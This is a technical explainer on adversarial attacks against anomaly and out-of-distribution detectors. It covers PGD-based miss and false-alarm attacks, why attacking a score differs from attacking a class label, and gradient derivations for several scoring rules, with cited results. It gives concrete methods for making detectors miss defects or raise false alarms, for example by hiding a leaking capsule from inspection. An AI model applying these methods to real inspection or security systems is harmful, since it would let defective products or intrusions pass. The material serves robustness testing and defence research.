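# Testing anomaly detectors against adversarial attacks: how attacks on a score differ from attacks on a classifier

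## What does an anomaly detector compute, and what counts as an attack on it?

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that differ markedly from what is normal in a given setting, such as a cracked part among sound ones or a burst of strange traffic on a company network. Card issuers, hospitals, factories and network operators use it. An adversarial attack on an anomaly detector is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the detector either miss an anomaly or flag something normal. Researchers first developed such attacks against classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into fixed classes, and the methods for attacking detectors are based on that work.

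### Score and threshold

An anomaly detector computes one number for each input, the anomaly score, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, model normal behaviour as a probability distribution with density $p^+(x)$ and call $x$ an anomaly if $p^+(x)$ is at or below some cut-off. In most applications nobody knows the true density, so a detector uses an estimate of it or some other quantity that tends to rise as the density falls. Here, a higher score always means a more anomalous input. Some authors use the opposite sign, and multiplying by −1 converts their scores.

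Detectors usually learn from normal inputs alone, because anomalies are rare and often expensive to obtain. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a critique of how researchers test industrial detectors, traces the lack of good datasets to the difficulty of acquiring images of defects. More data would only partly help, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so a collection of past defects rarely represents the next one. In practice, the training data may include some anomalies, since engineers take a large body of unlabelled data and assume that nearly all of it is normal. If a machine had begun to fail while they were recording, its data will contaminate the set. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the detectors' weakness under attack to training on normal data alone, since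 data without anomalies cannot contain perturbed anomalies either.

The people who set the threshold often lack labelled anomalies too. *$K^4$* (2025), a paper on finding anomalies in computer logs, describes setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of the training scores, such as the 95th. At the 95th percentile, roughly one normal input in twenty raises a false alarm, which means about 500 false rejects a day on a production line that makes 10,000 good parts a day. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) sets the threshold at the mean training score plus five standard deviations, on the assumption that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. If they followed it exactly, about one normal input in 3.5 million would exceed the threshold. But real scores often have a long right tail, and under an exponential distribution the same rule would flag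 about one normal input in 400. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms.

### What the score measures

Many detectors use reconstruction error. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses the input with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $D$. The score is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction, $s(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$. A network trained on normal inputs usually rebuilds anomalies badly (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024, *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*), so a large error points to an anomaly.

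Where a classifier already exists, its confidence can be turned into an anomaly score. The classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Reversing its sign gives a score that tends to be higher for them. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) call this method simple but effective.

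Other detectors measure distance in feature space, which is the distance between the lists of numbers that an inner layer of a neural network produces for different inputs. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because a dog with similar fur can be closer to a given cat, pixel by pixel, than other cats are. Deep SVDD, one of the deep models covered in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), maps normal inputs near one central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class average, corrected for how widely the features spread in each direction.

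A density-based detector fits an explicit probability model to normal data and scores each input by its negative log-likelihood, so improbable inputs score high. This approach comes closest to the statistical definition of an anomaly, but it generally needs the most data.

All of these scores can fail without an attacker. Ruff and colleagues note that a reconstruction model may rebuild some anomalies well, and that compression in a learned feature map may leave blind spots.

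### Three tasks that share the word "detection"

In plain anomaly detection, such as finding defects on a production line or intrusions on a network, the normal inputs form a single group with no class labels.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection starts from a classifier. Normal inputs are the kinds that the classifier learned to sort, and the detector should flag everything else. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of an autonomous car trained on city streets that encounters off-road terrain. Class labels for the normal inputs help with detection, and many OOD methods depend on them, so Mirzaei and colleagues consider those methods unusable for plain anomaly detection.

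A third line of work aims to detect inputs altered to fool a classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions stop signs that vision systems misread as speed limit signs after such tampering. A stop sign belongs to a class that the classifier knows, so an OOD detector that accepts the altered sign has not necessarily failed at its own task. Karunanayake and colleagues separate this case from attacks on the OOD detector itself, which try to make it accept an unfamiliar input or reject a familiar one. Papers in both areas use the terms "robustness" and "detection", but a defence that works in one area can be useless in the other.

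### Measuring a detector without an attacker

The usual summary figure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and three anomalous inputs score 4, 7 and 9. The anomalous input scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of one normal and one anomalous input, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a detector that ranks every anomalous input above every normal one gets 1.

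AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes comparisons easy, but a factory has to run its detector at one threshold. The false positive rate at a fixed detection rate is more relevant to the factory. Testers lower the threshold until the detector flags a chosen share of the anomalous inputs, say 95%, and then report the share of normal inputs it also flags. In the small example, a threshold low enough to flag all three anomalies also flags the normal input that scored 6, so the false positive rate is 25%. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* includes a measure of this type, on the grounds that letting a defective part through costs far more than rejecting a good one.

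### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. In most research the attacker starts from an ordinary input $x$ and looks for a nearby $x'$ that the system gets wrong.

Whether an attack counts depends on the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits, for example, could replace the whole image. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters completely, while a black-box attacker may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, and sometimes not even that. Researchers mostly test against white-box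 attackers, following an old rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change. The most common measure of size for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value. An $\ell_2$ budget instead limits the straight-line distance between the original image and the perturbed one.

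Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 as commonly used for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Such small changes can do so much damage because the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in its own direction.

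### PGD on a classifier

The standard attack within such a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work on robust image classifiers. It needs white-box access and a loss $L(x,y)$, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The attacker tries to make the loss as large as possible:

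1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value.
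5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and submit the last image.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Take a red value of 120 that starts at 125. Two upward steps would bring it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign later, the value moves back down.

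They also used the attack to train the network, by showing it perturbed images with the correct labels. This method is called adversarial training. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 87.3% of unaltered images. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step version of the attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Measured accuracy therefore depends on the strength of the attack used in the test.

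PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss higher ones. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Their evidence came from classifier loss on two image datasets and may not apply to a detector's score.

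### Miss attacks and false-alarm attacks

To turn PGD against an anomaly detector, the attacker replaces the loss with the anomaly score $s(x)$ and picks a direction:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+d\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x^{t}))\big).$$

The steps lower an anomalous input's score when $d=-1$ (a miss attack) and raise a normal input's score when $d=+1$ (a false-alarm attack). Cao and colleagues ran PGD in both directions against five industrial detectors on images of toothbrushes, with a budget of only 2/255. AUROC, which had been between 0.85 and 1.00, fell to zero for all five, meaning every perturbed defective brush scored below every perturbed good one.

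In a miss attack on pharmaceutical inspection, for example, a camera photographs a leaking capsule and the attacker alters the image slightly before it reaches the detector. The score drops below the threshold, and the capsule goes into the box. A supplier with a bad batch to sell might want this, and so might a saboteur. *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing* (2025) lists compromised product quality, along with equipment damage and downtime, among the possible results of attacks on factories.

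An example of a false-alarm attack is altering the image of a sound circuit board so that it scores above the threshold. One rejected board costs little, but a steady run of them fills the scrap bin or stops production, which could benefit a competitor or an extortionist. In the trade press article *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, Amos (2025) warns that attackers could make good parts look defective or halt an entire line, and that they might do it with a physical patch in view of the camera. Basic PGD assumes the attacker can change pixel values directly, which is easier than using a patch.

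The two attacks may not matter equally to a defender. Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so a threat model can leave out the opposite error. But NIST stresses that anomaly detection in cybersecurity needs very low rates of both errors.

Real attackers may not use gradients. In a study described by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Gradient attacks such as PGD are still worth running as tests, even where nobody expects a sophisticated attacker, because they search for the worst case directly. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion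 trials.

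## Why is changing a score different from changing a class label?

PGD on a classifier and PGD on an anomaly detector differ only in the function the attacker tries to increase. This difference matters most in OOD detection, where the classifier and the detector usually share a network. A tester can attack the classifier, see that the detector still works, and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

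### The two objectives

A label attack starts from an input $x$ whose true class is $y$ and looks for

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon} L(x',y).$$

The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y(x')$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. The attack succeeds when any other class has the highest probability.

Cao and colleagues replace the loss with the anomaly score, which they write as $A(x)$:

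$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon} y\,A(x'),\qquad y=+1\text{ for a normal input},\quad y=-1\text{ for an anomalous one}.$$

One formula covers both false-alarm attacks and miss attacks, with $y$ serving the same purpose as the direction $d$ in the update rule given earlier. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same signs for whole images and for the individual pixels of a map showing where a defect is. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) applies these signs to detectors that learn from only a few images.

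In the formula for a label attack, $y$ is one of the classifier's classes, while in the formula for a score attack it is just a sign. An anomalous input in OOD detection belongs to none of the classes, so it has no true label for a label attack to push it away from. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, avoided this problem by following the gradient of the score itself, upwards or downwards. He used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, as the normal data and perturbed 128 anomalous images from CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the AUROC of a detector based on the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.94 to 0.27.

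A classifier loss can also be used for a miss attack if someone supplies a substitute label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe a defence called ALOE, which trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class when an input is anomalous. Its training attack pushes the probabilities as far as possible from that even split, which tends to make the classifier confident about an input it should not recognise.

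### A three-class example

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and the anomaly score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. For each input, it produces three raw numbers called logits, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_j=e^{z_j}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3})$. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The highest probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, so the anomaly score is 0.33.

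| | Logits | Predicted class | Highest probability | Anomaly score | Loss on class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| After a label attack | (1.5, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| After a score attack | (4, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Suppose the input is anomalous and the threshold is 0.3, so the detector flags the original. The label attack changes the predicted class but also raises the score to 0.53, which makes the input look more anomalous. The score attack keeps the predicted class and lowers the score to 0.06, so the detector no longer flags the input. A tester who counted changed labels would record only the label attack as a success, although only the score attack fooled the detector. The example shows only the direction in which each attack moves the score. The score attack changes the logits much more, so a pixel budget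 that allows the label attack might not allow the score attack.

While class 1 has the highest probability, a label attack moves in the same direction as a false-alarm attack and in exactly the opposite direction to a miss attack. The score is then $1-p_1$, which equals $1-e^{-L}$, so it rises whenever the loss $L$ on class 1 rises. Once class 2 overtakes class 1, the label attack can still increase the loss by shifting more probability to class 2, but the score then falls as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong class. At logits of (0, 4, 0), the highest probability is 0.96 and the score is 0.04. A false-alarm attack would aim for three equal logits, where the score reaches its maximum of 0.67.

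Kalita and Singh (2026) found this overconfidence in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They perturbed images using PGD with a budget of 2/255 and checked whether low softmax confidence distinguished the perturbed images from the originals. The AUROC was 0.37, so in most pairs of a perturbed and an original image, the perturbed one had higher confidence. A label attack can therefore raise or lower the anomaly score, depending on how far it pushes the image, which makes it a poor test of a detector.

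A score also changes gradually as the logits move, whereas a label stays the same until it flips. Kalita and Singh prove that a label can flip only if the logits move by at least $1/\sqrt2$ times the gap between the top two. The gap in the example is 1, so no shift shorter than 0.71 can change the label. The score has no such minimum, and raising the first logit by 0.1 lowers it from 0.33 to 0.31. A normal input that scores 0.32 will then rank above this anomalous one, which reduces AUROC.

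Some attackers want both a wrong label and a low anomaly score. For that case, the attack objective in *TriScore* (2026) has one term for the classifier's loss and another for the detector's score, with a weight to balance them.

### Attacking the classifier and the detector of the same defence

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-tested several earlier defences and measured how much the attack's objective matters. One of these defences was OSAD, which combines adversarial training with denoising layers and an extra task of rebuilding the clean image from a perturbed one. Its developers had tested its detection ability by attacking only the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it once through the classifier's loss and once with an end-to-end attack, which optimises the final detection score through every step that produces it. They also ran both attacks on their own method,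 ATD, in which a separate network learns to tell normal inputs from anomalous ones. The normal inputs were CIFAR-10 images.

| | OSAD | ATD |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUROC, no attack | 0.827 | 0.943 |
| Detection AUROC, classifier attacked | 0.813 | 0.918 |
| Detection AUROC, detector attacked | 0.544 | 0.837 |
| Classification accuracy, classifier attacked | 0.419 | 0.622 |
| Classification accuracy, detector attacked | 0.777 | 0.847 |

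OSAD's detection AUROC fell by only 0.014 when the attack targeted its classifier, but by 0.283, to near chance, when the attack targeted its detector. Its classification accuracy fell to 0.419 under the classifier attack but stayed at 0.777 under the detector attack. ATD's AUROC fell by 0.025 under the classifier attack and by 0.106 under the detector attack. Testing only with the classifier attack would therefore have overstated the robustness of both detectors, though ATD's by much less.

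The comparison covers two defences and one set of normal images. It probably doesn't cover miss attacks, because its detection figures under attack match those the same paper reports for perturbing only normal inputs at 8/255. This makes the result for OSAD more striking, because label attacks and score attacks at least start out alike when they aim to cause false alarms. The overconfidence that follows a flipped label may partly explain the result. But OSAD's figures here are for a score called OpenMax, which recalibrates the logits before turning them into probabilities, so the algebra of the three-class example applies only loosely.

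Later researchers have often attacked the score directly. For instance, in *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) used end-to-end attacks on both normal and anomalous inputs to test every method they compared.

### Is a detector just a classifier with two classes?

One could argue that attacks on anomaly detectors need no separate treatment, because a detector with a threshold is a classifier with two classes, normal and anomalous. Cao and colleagues turn their detector into such a classifier to prove guarantees about it, by picking a threshold $h$ and labeling an input anomalous if $A(x)>h$. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) credits Steinwart and colleagues (2005) with observing that finding the regions where normal data are dense amounts to classifying normal data against some distribution of anomalies. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*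 (2025) builds on this and uses a standard measure of classification error to judge detectors.

For attacks on a fixed detector, the objection is correct. To see why, let the two-class classifier give an input the probability $\sigma(A(x)-h)$ of being anomalous, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its cross-entropy loss on the true label is

$$L(x,y)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,y(A(x)-h)}\big),$$

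and the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sigma\big(y(A(x)-h)\big)\;y\,\nabla_x A(x).$$

The factor in front is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of any component of the gradient, and PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only those signs. Maximising the loss therefore takes the same steps as maximising $y\,A(x)$ and produces the same image. The same holds for the $\ell_2$ version of PGD that Cao and colleagues use, because it divides the gradient by its length, which cancels the factor.

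The argument works for any function $g$ with a positive slope, since $\nabla g(A)=g'(A)\,\nabla A$. Ruff and colleagues note that many detectors estimate an increasing function of the density, such as its logarithm, instead of the density itself. This choice doesn't affect sign-based PGD, or AUROC, because an increasing function keeps the scores in the same order.

Rounding can break the equivalence. Suppose an anomalous input scores 20 above the threshold and the detector reports the probability $\sigma(20)$. The true value is about two billionths below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computer then evaluates the slope of $\sigma$, which is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, as zero, so PGD has no gradient sign to follow and the attack stops. The gradient of $A$ itself may still be usable, and an attacker who notices the problem will switch to it. A test that keeps using the vanished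 gradient can therefore make a weak detector look strong.

### Where the two-class view falls short

The equivalence covers the detector's own score and increasing functions of it, but not other outputs of the same network, and even closely related outputs can require different attacks. The *RODEO* detector is a classifier with one class for each kind of normal input and an extra class for artificial anomalies. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues describe its anomaly score in one place as the logit of the extra class and in another as its softmax probability. Suppose the third class in the earlier example is the extra one. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 leaves the third logit at 0 but cuts the third probability from 0.09 to 0.02. An attacker could therefore lower the score by raising the first logit if the score is the probability, but not if it is the logit. A tester has to attack whichever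 quantity the deployed detector compares with its threshold.

The results that Fort reports show how much can depend on the scoring rule. He computed three scores from one image network and attacked each of them at 1/255:

| Score | AUROC before attack | AUROC after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |

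The relative version subtracts the input's distance to the normal data as a whole, so it measures how much closer the input is to one particular class. Before the attack, the three scores performed about equally well. Fort used only a simple 30-step gradient attack, so a stronger one might reduce the 0.72 considerably.

Another difference is that a detector's operator chooses the threshold after training and may change it later, whereas a classifier normally follows a fixed rule of picking the class with the highest probability. Suppose a factory flags parts that score above 0.30 and an attacker stops as soon as a defective part reaches 0.29. If the factory lowers its threshold to 0.25, it will catch the part. An attacker who does not know the threshold should therefore keep lowering the score until the perturbation budget runs out, which is what maximising $y\,A(x)$ does. Lowering the threshold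 is of limited help against that attack. In the three-class example, the perturbed anomaly scored 0.06, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag every normal input that the classifier recognises with less than 94% confidence.

False alarms and misses may also have very different consequences, and a detector can be more vulnerable to attacks that cause one than the other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested one type of image network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.136 when they perturbed the normal inputs and to 0.495 when they perturbed the anomalous ones. With the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 0.975 to 0.448 and 0.172 respectively. Neither score is usable under attacks of this size, but a single robustness figure would hide that the Mahalanobis score is more vulnerable to attacks that cause false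 alarms and the maximum softmax probability to attacks that cause misses.

A spam filter is an ordinary two-class classifier, but it also has an adjustable threshold, and one kind of error is worse than the other. These features therefore do not refute the objection, though they are good reasons to test the two directions separately and to push each score as far as the budget allows.

### The missing class

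The lack of a complete sample of anomalies is a more serious problem for the two-class view. A spam filter can at least train on many real spam messages. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* acknowledges that its two-class formulation needs the unknown distribution of anomalies at test time. Detectors that train only on normal data replace this distribution with a constant, which assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) points out that many classic methods make this assumption implicitly. A classifier trained to separate normal inputs from random noise would apply the assumption directly, but in high dimensions it would need an enormous number of noise samples. Experiments in the same paper suggest that this difficulty is much smaller for deep networks that work with images, and *Rethinking Assumptions in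 Deep Anomaly Detection* reports the same when the example anomalies are natural images.

A detector trained on poorly chosen example anomalies can fail even without an attacker. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting. In a two-dimensional illustration, normal inputs form a tight cluster at (0, 0) and the training anomalies form another at (10, 0). The best boundary between them is the vertical line x = 5. If the real anomalies lie around (−10, 0), they are on the same side of the line as the normal inputs, and the detector misses all of them. Its error rate is then 50% on a test with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs. If the training anomalies had instead been spread all around the normal inputs, on a circle of radius 10, the best boundary would have been a circle of radius 5, and the detector would have caught real anomalies anywhere on the outer circle.

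In the same picture, suppose the real anomalies lie at (10, 0) but the training anomalies lie further out, at (16, 0). The boundary moves to 8, so an attacker can hide a real anomaly by shifting it only slightly more than 2 units. If the training anomalies were also at (10, 0), the shift would have to exceed 5 units. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues prove more generally that, for small budgets, the error rate under attack rises the further the training anomalies lie beyond the real ones.

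The gap weakens adversarial training most. Cao and colleagues tried it on two industrial anomaly detectors, with only normal images to perturb. They tested the detectors on BTAD, a set of photographs of three industrial products, using PGD in both directions at 2/255. Adversarial training raised CFA's average AUROC under attack from 0.15 to 0.26 but lowered FastFlow's from 0.12 to 0.05. All four values are far below chance (0.5), so adversarial training on normal images alone did not protect either detector.

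Training with artificial anomalies helps, but how much depends heavily on which ones are used. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues trained their detector adversarially with several sets of them and attacked each version with 1,000 steps of PGD. Across six image collections, the average AUROC under attack was 0.07 with random noise as the artificial anomalies, 0.37 with ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and 0.66 with images they had generated to resemble the normal inputs closely. On head scans, the AUROC was 0.01 with the photographs and 0.69 with the generated images. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of industrial defects, even the generated images gave an AUROC of only 0.15.

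Testers, like the people who train detectors, have examples of only some kinds of anomalies. They can run attacks only on those examples, so a detector that withstands attacks on scratched and dented parts may still fail against an attack on a cracked one.

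## How is an attack built for each kind of anomaly score?

PGD works on any anomaly score with a usable gradient, so building an attack is mostly a matter of differentiating the score. Most scores have two parts. A neural network $f$ turns the input into features, logits or a reconstruction, and a short formula $g$ turns that output into one number. By the chain rule, the gradient of $s(x)=g(f(x))$ is

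$$\nabla_x s=J_f(x)^\top\,\nabla g\big(f(x)\big),$$

where the Jacobian $J_f$ is a table of how fast each network output changes with each input value. Standard software handles the Jacobian in the same way for every detector. The formula $g$ determines which outputs the attack changes, and some formulas leave the attacker with a gradient too weak or too erratic to follow.

### Reconstruction error

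An autoencoder's score is $s(x)=\lVert x-r(x)\rVert^2$, where $r(x)=D(E(x))$ is the reconstruction. Let $e=x-r(x)$ be the residual and $J$ the Jacobian of $r$. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the input by $\delta$ and the reconstruction by about $J\delta$, so the residual changes by about $(I-J)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Its squared length then changes by about $2e^\top(I-J)\delta$, which gives the gradient

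$$\nabla_x s=2(I-J)^\top\big(x-r(x)\big)=2e-2J^\top e.$$

A miss attack can therefore shrink the error by making the input more like its reconstruction (the $2e$ term) or by making the reconstruction more like the input (the $2J^\top e$ term).

Only the first way works against principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest reconstruction model. PCA finds the flat subspace that best fits the normal data and rebuilds every input as the nearest point in that subspace. The residual is perpendicular to the subspace, so no change to the reconstruction can reduce it. The term $J^\top e$ is therefore zero, and the gradient is $2e$.

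Suppose the residual of an anomalous input is (3, 4), measured along two perpendicular directions that are both perpendicular to the subspace. Its length is 5, and the detector flags any input whose residual is longer than 4. The smallest miss attack adds (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, and leaves a residual of (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. A shorter perturbation cannot succeed, because a perturbation can shorten the residual by at most its own length. In PCA, the residual is the anomalous part of the input, so the attacker has to remove a fifth of the anomaly to avoid detection.

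With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, an attacker can shorten the residual $e$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert e\rVert_1/\lVert e\rVert_2$, where $\lVert e\rVert_1$ is the sum of its absolute values and $\lVert e\rVert_2$ is its length. If the residual is spread evenly over $k$ pixel values, this limit is $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, it is 0.31 for a small mark that covers 100 values and 1.74 for a change across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can therefore shrink PCA's residual less when the defect is small and sharp than when a faint difference covers the whole image.

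A deep autoencoder lacks this protection because its reconstructions lie on a curved surface, and the decoder can often reproduce part of the anomaly when given the right code. Suppose, for illustration, that a small perturbation moves the reconstruction 20 times as far as it moves the input, straight towards the anomaly. A perturbation of 0.05 units then shortens the residual from 5 to about 4 while leaving the anomaly almost unchanged. Ordinary training on normal inputs does nothing to limit this factor around anomalous ones.

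A false-alarm attack that starts from a normal input cannot move if the autoencoder rebuilds that input perfectly, because the residual and the gradient are both zero. PGD's random starting point usually solves this.

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) studied miss attacks on this score in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*. Their data came from a testbed on which experimenters had staged physical attacks at known times, and the anomalies were the intervals when those attacks took place. In their scenario, the adversary perturbs the data to make these intervals look normal.

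Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, attacked in both directions, raising the error of normal inputs and lowering that of anomalous ones. Their results for a plain autoencoder were:

| Images | Budget | AUROC before attack | AUROC after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.051 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.088 |
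| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.034 |
| MVTec AD (industrial defects) | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.032 |
| ShanghaiTech (surveillance video) | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.034 |

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rows are the most informative, because on CIFAR-10 and the surveillance video the detector barely beat chance even before the attack. Shrinking every image to 32 by 32 pixels probably contributed to the poor pre-attack result on MVTec AD, where many defects are small. Six more elaborate versions of the autoencoder were also vulnerable, ending between 0.056 and 0.295 on MNIST.

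To imitate an attacker who cannot see the detector, Lo and colleagues also computed perturbations on a different autoencoder and applied them to the plain one. This worked much less well on MNIST, where AUROC was still 0.790, but it cut AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.550 to 0.227. In another test, the attacker could change only the outermost ring of pixels, by up to 160/255 on MNIST, and AUROC fell to 0.014. Changing the border directly increases the reconstruction error of a normal digit, so false alarms may account for much of this fall. To hide an anomalous digit by changing only the border, the attacker would have to change how the autoencoder reconstructs the digit.

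### Confidence and energy scores

For a score based on the maximum softmax probability, $s=1-p_m$, where $m$ is the class with the highest probability. Its slopes with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_m}=-p_m(1-p_m),\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}=p_m\,p_j\quad(j\ne m).$$

A miss attack therefore raises the top logit and lowers the others, especially the runner-up. With the logits (2, 1, 0) from the earlier three-class example, the slopes are −0.22, 0.16 and 0.06. They always add to zero, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

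The energy score uses the same logits but depends on their overall level:

$$s=-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}=-p_j.$$

In a miss attack on the energy score, the attacker tries to raise every logit, especially the top one. The energy score's slopes for the same example are −0.67, −0.24 and −0.09. Raising all three logits by 1 lowers the energy score from −2.41 to −3.41 but leaves the confidence score at 0.33. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Changing the logits to (2.2, 0, −1) lowers the confidence score from 0.33 to 0.13 but raises the energy score from −2.41 to −2.34. A perturbation that hides an anomaly from one score may therefore make it a little easier to detect with the other.

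The scores also differ in how easily a false-alarm attack can start. At logits of (20, 0, 0), 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, and the confidence score's slope for the top logit becomes zero. The slopes for the other two logits survive at about two billionths each, but they become zero as well if the top logit leads by more than about 100. The slopes of the energy score always add up to −1, so at least one of them is usable. An attacker who faces the confidence score can replace it with

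$$\ln\sum_{j\ne m}e^{z_j}-z_m,$$

which ranks inputs in the same order and does not flatten out.

### Distance from the class averages

A Mahalanobis detector works with a feature vector $z=f(x)$, usually from the layer just before the logits. For each class $k$ it stores the average $\mu_k$ of the normal features, along with one matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely features spread around their class averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

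$$s(x)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k),\qquad \nabla_z s=2\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_{k^*}),$$

where $k^*$ is the nearest class. The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the most weight to directions in which normal features hardly vary. Suppose there are two features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an input lies 0.3 from the class average in each. The first contributes 0.09 to the score and the second contributes 9. The slopes are 0.6 and 60, so the attack works almost entirely on the second feature. Quiet directions of this kind help the detector notice unfamiliar images, but they also let a false-alarm attack add a lot to the score with a tiny change in the features.

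The relative Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance minus the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the normal data. If the features vary independently and one of them has the same average in every class, that feature adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it. This may be why the relative version held up better in Fort's earlier comparison, where its AUROC under attack was 0.72, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary version.

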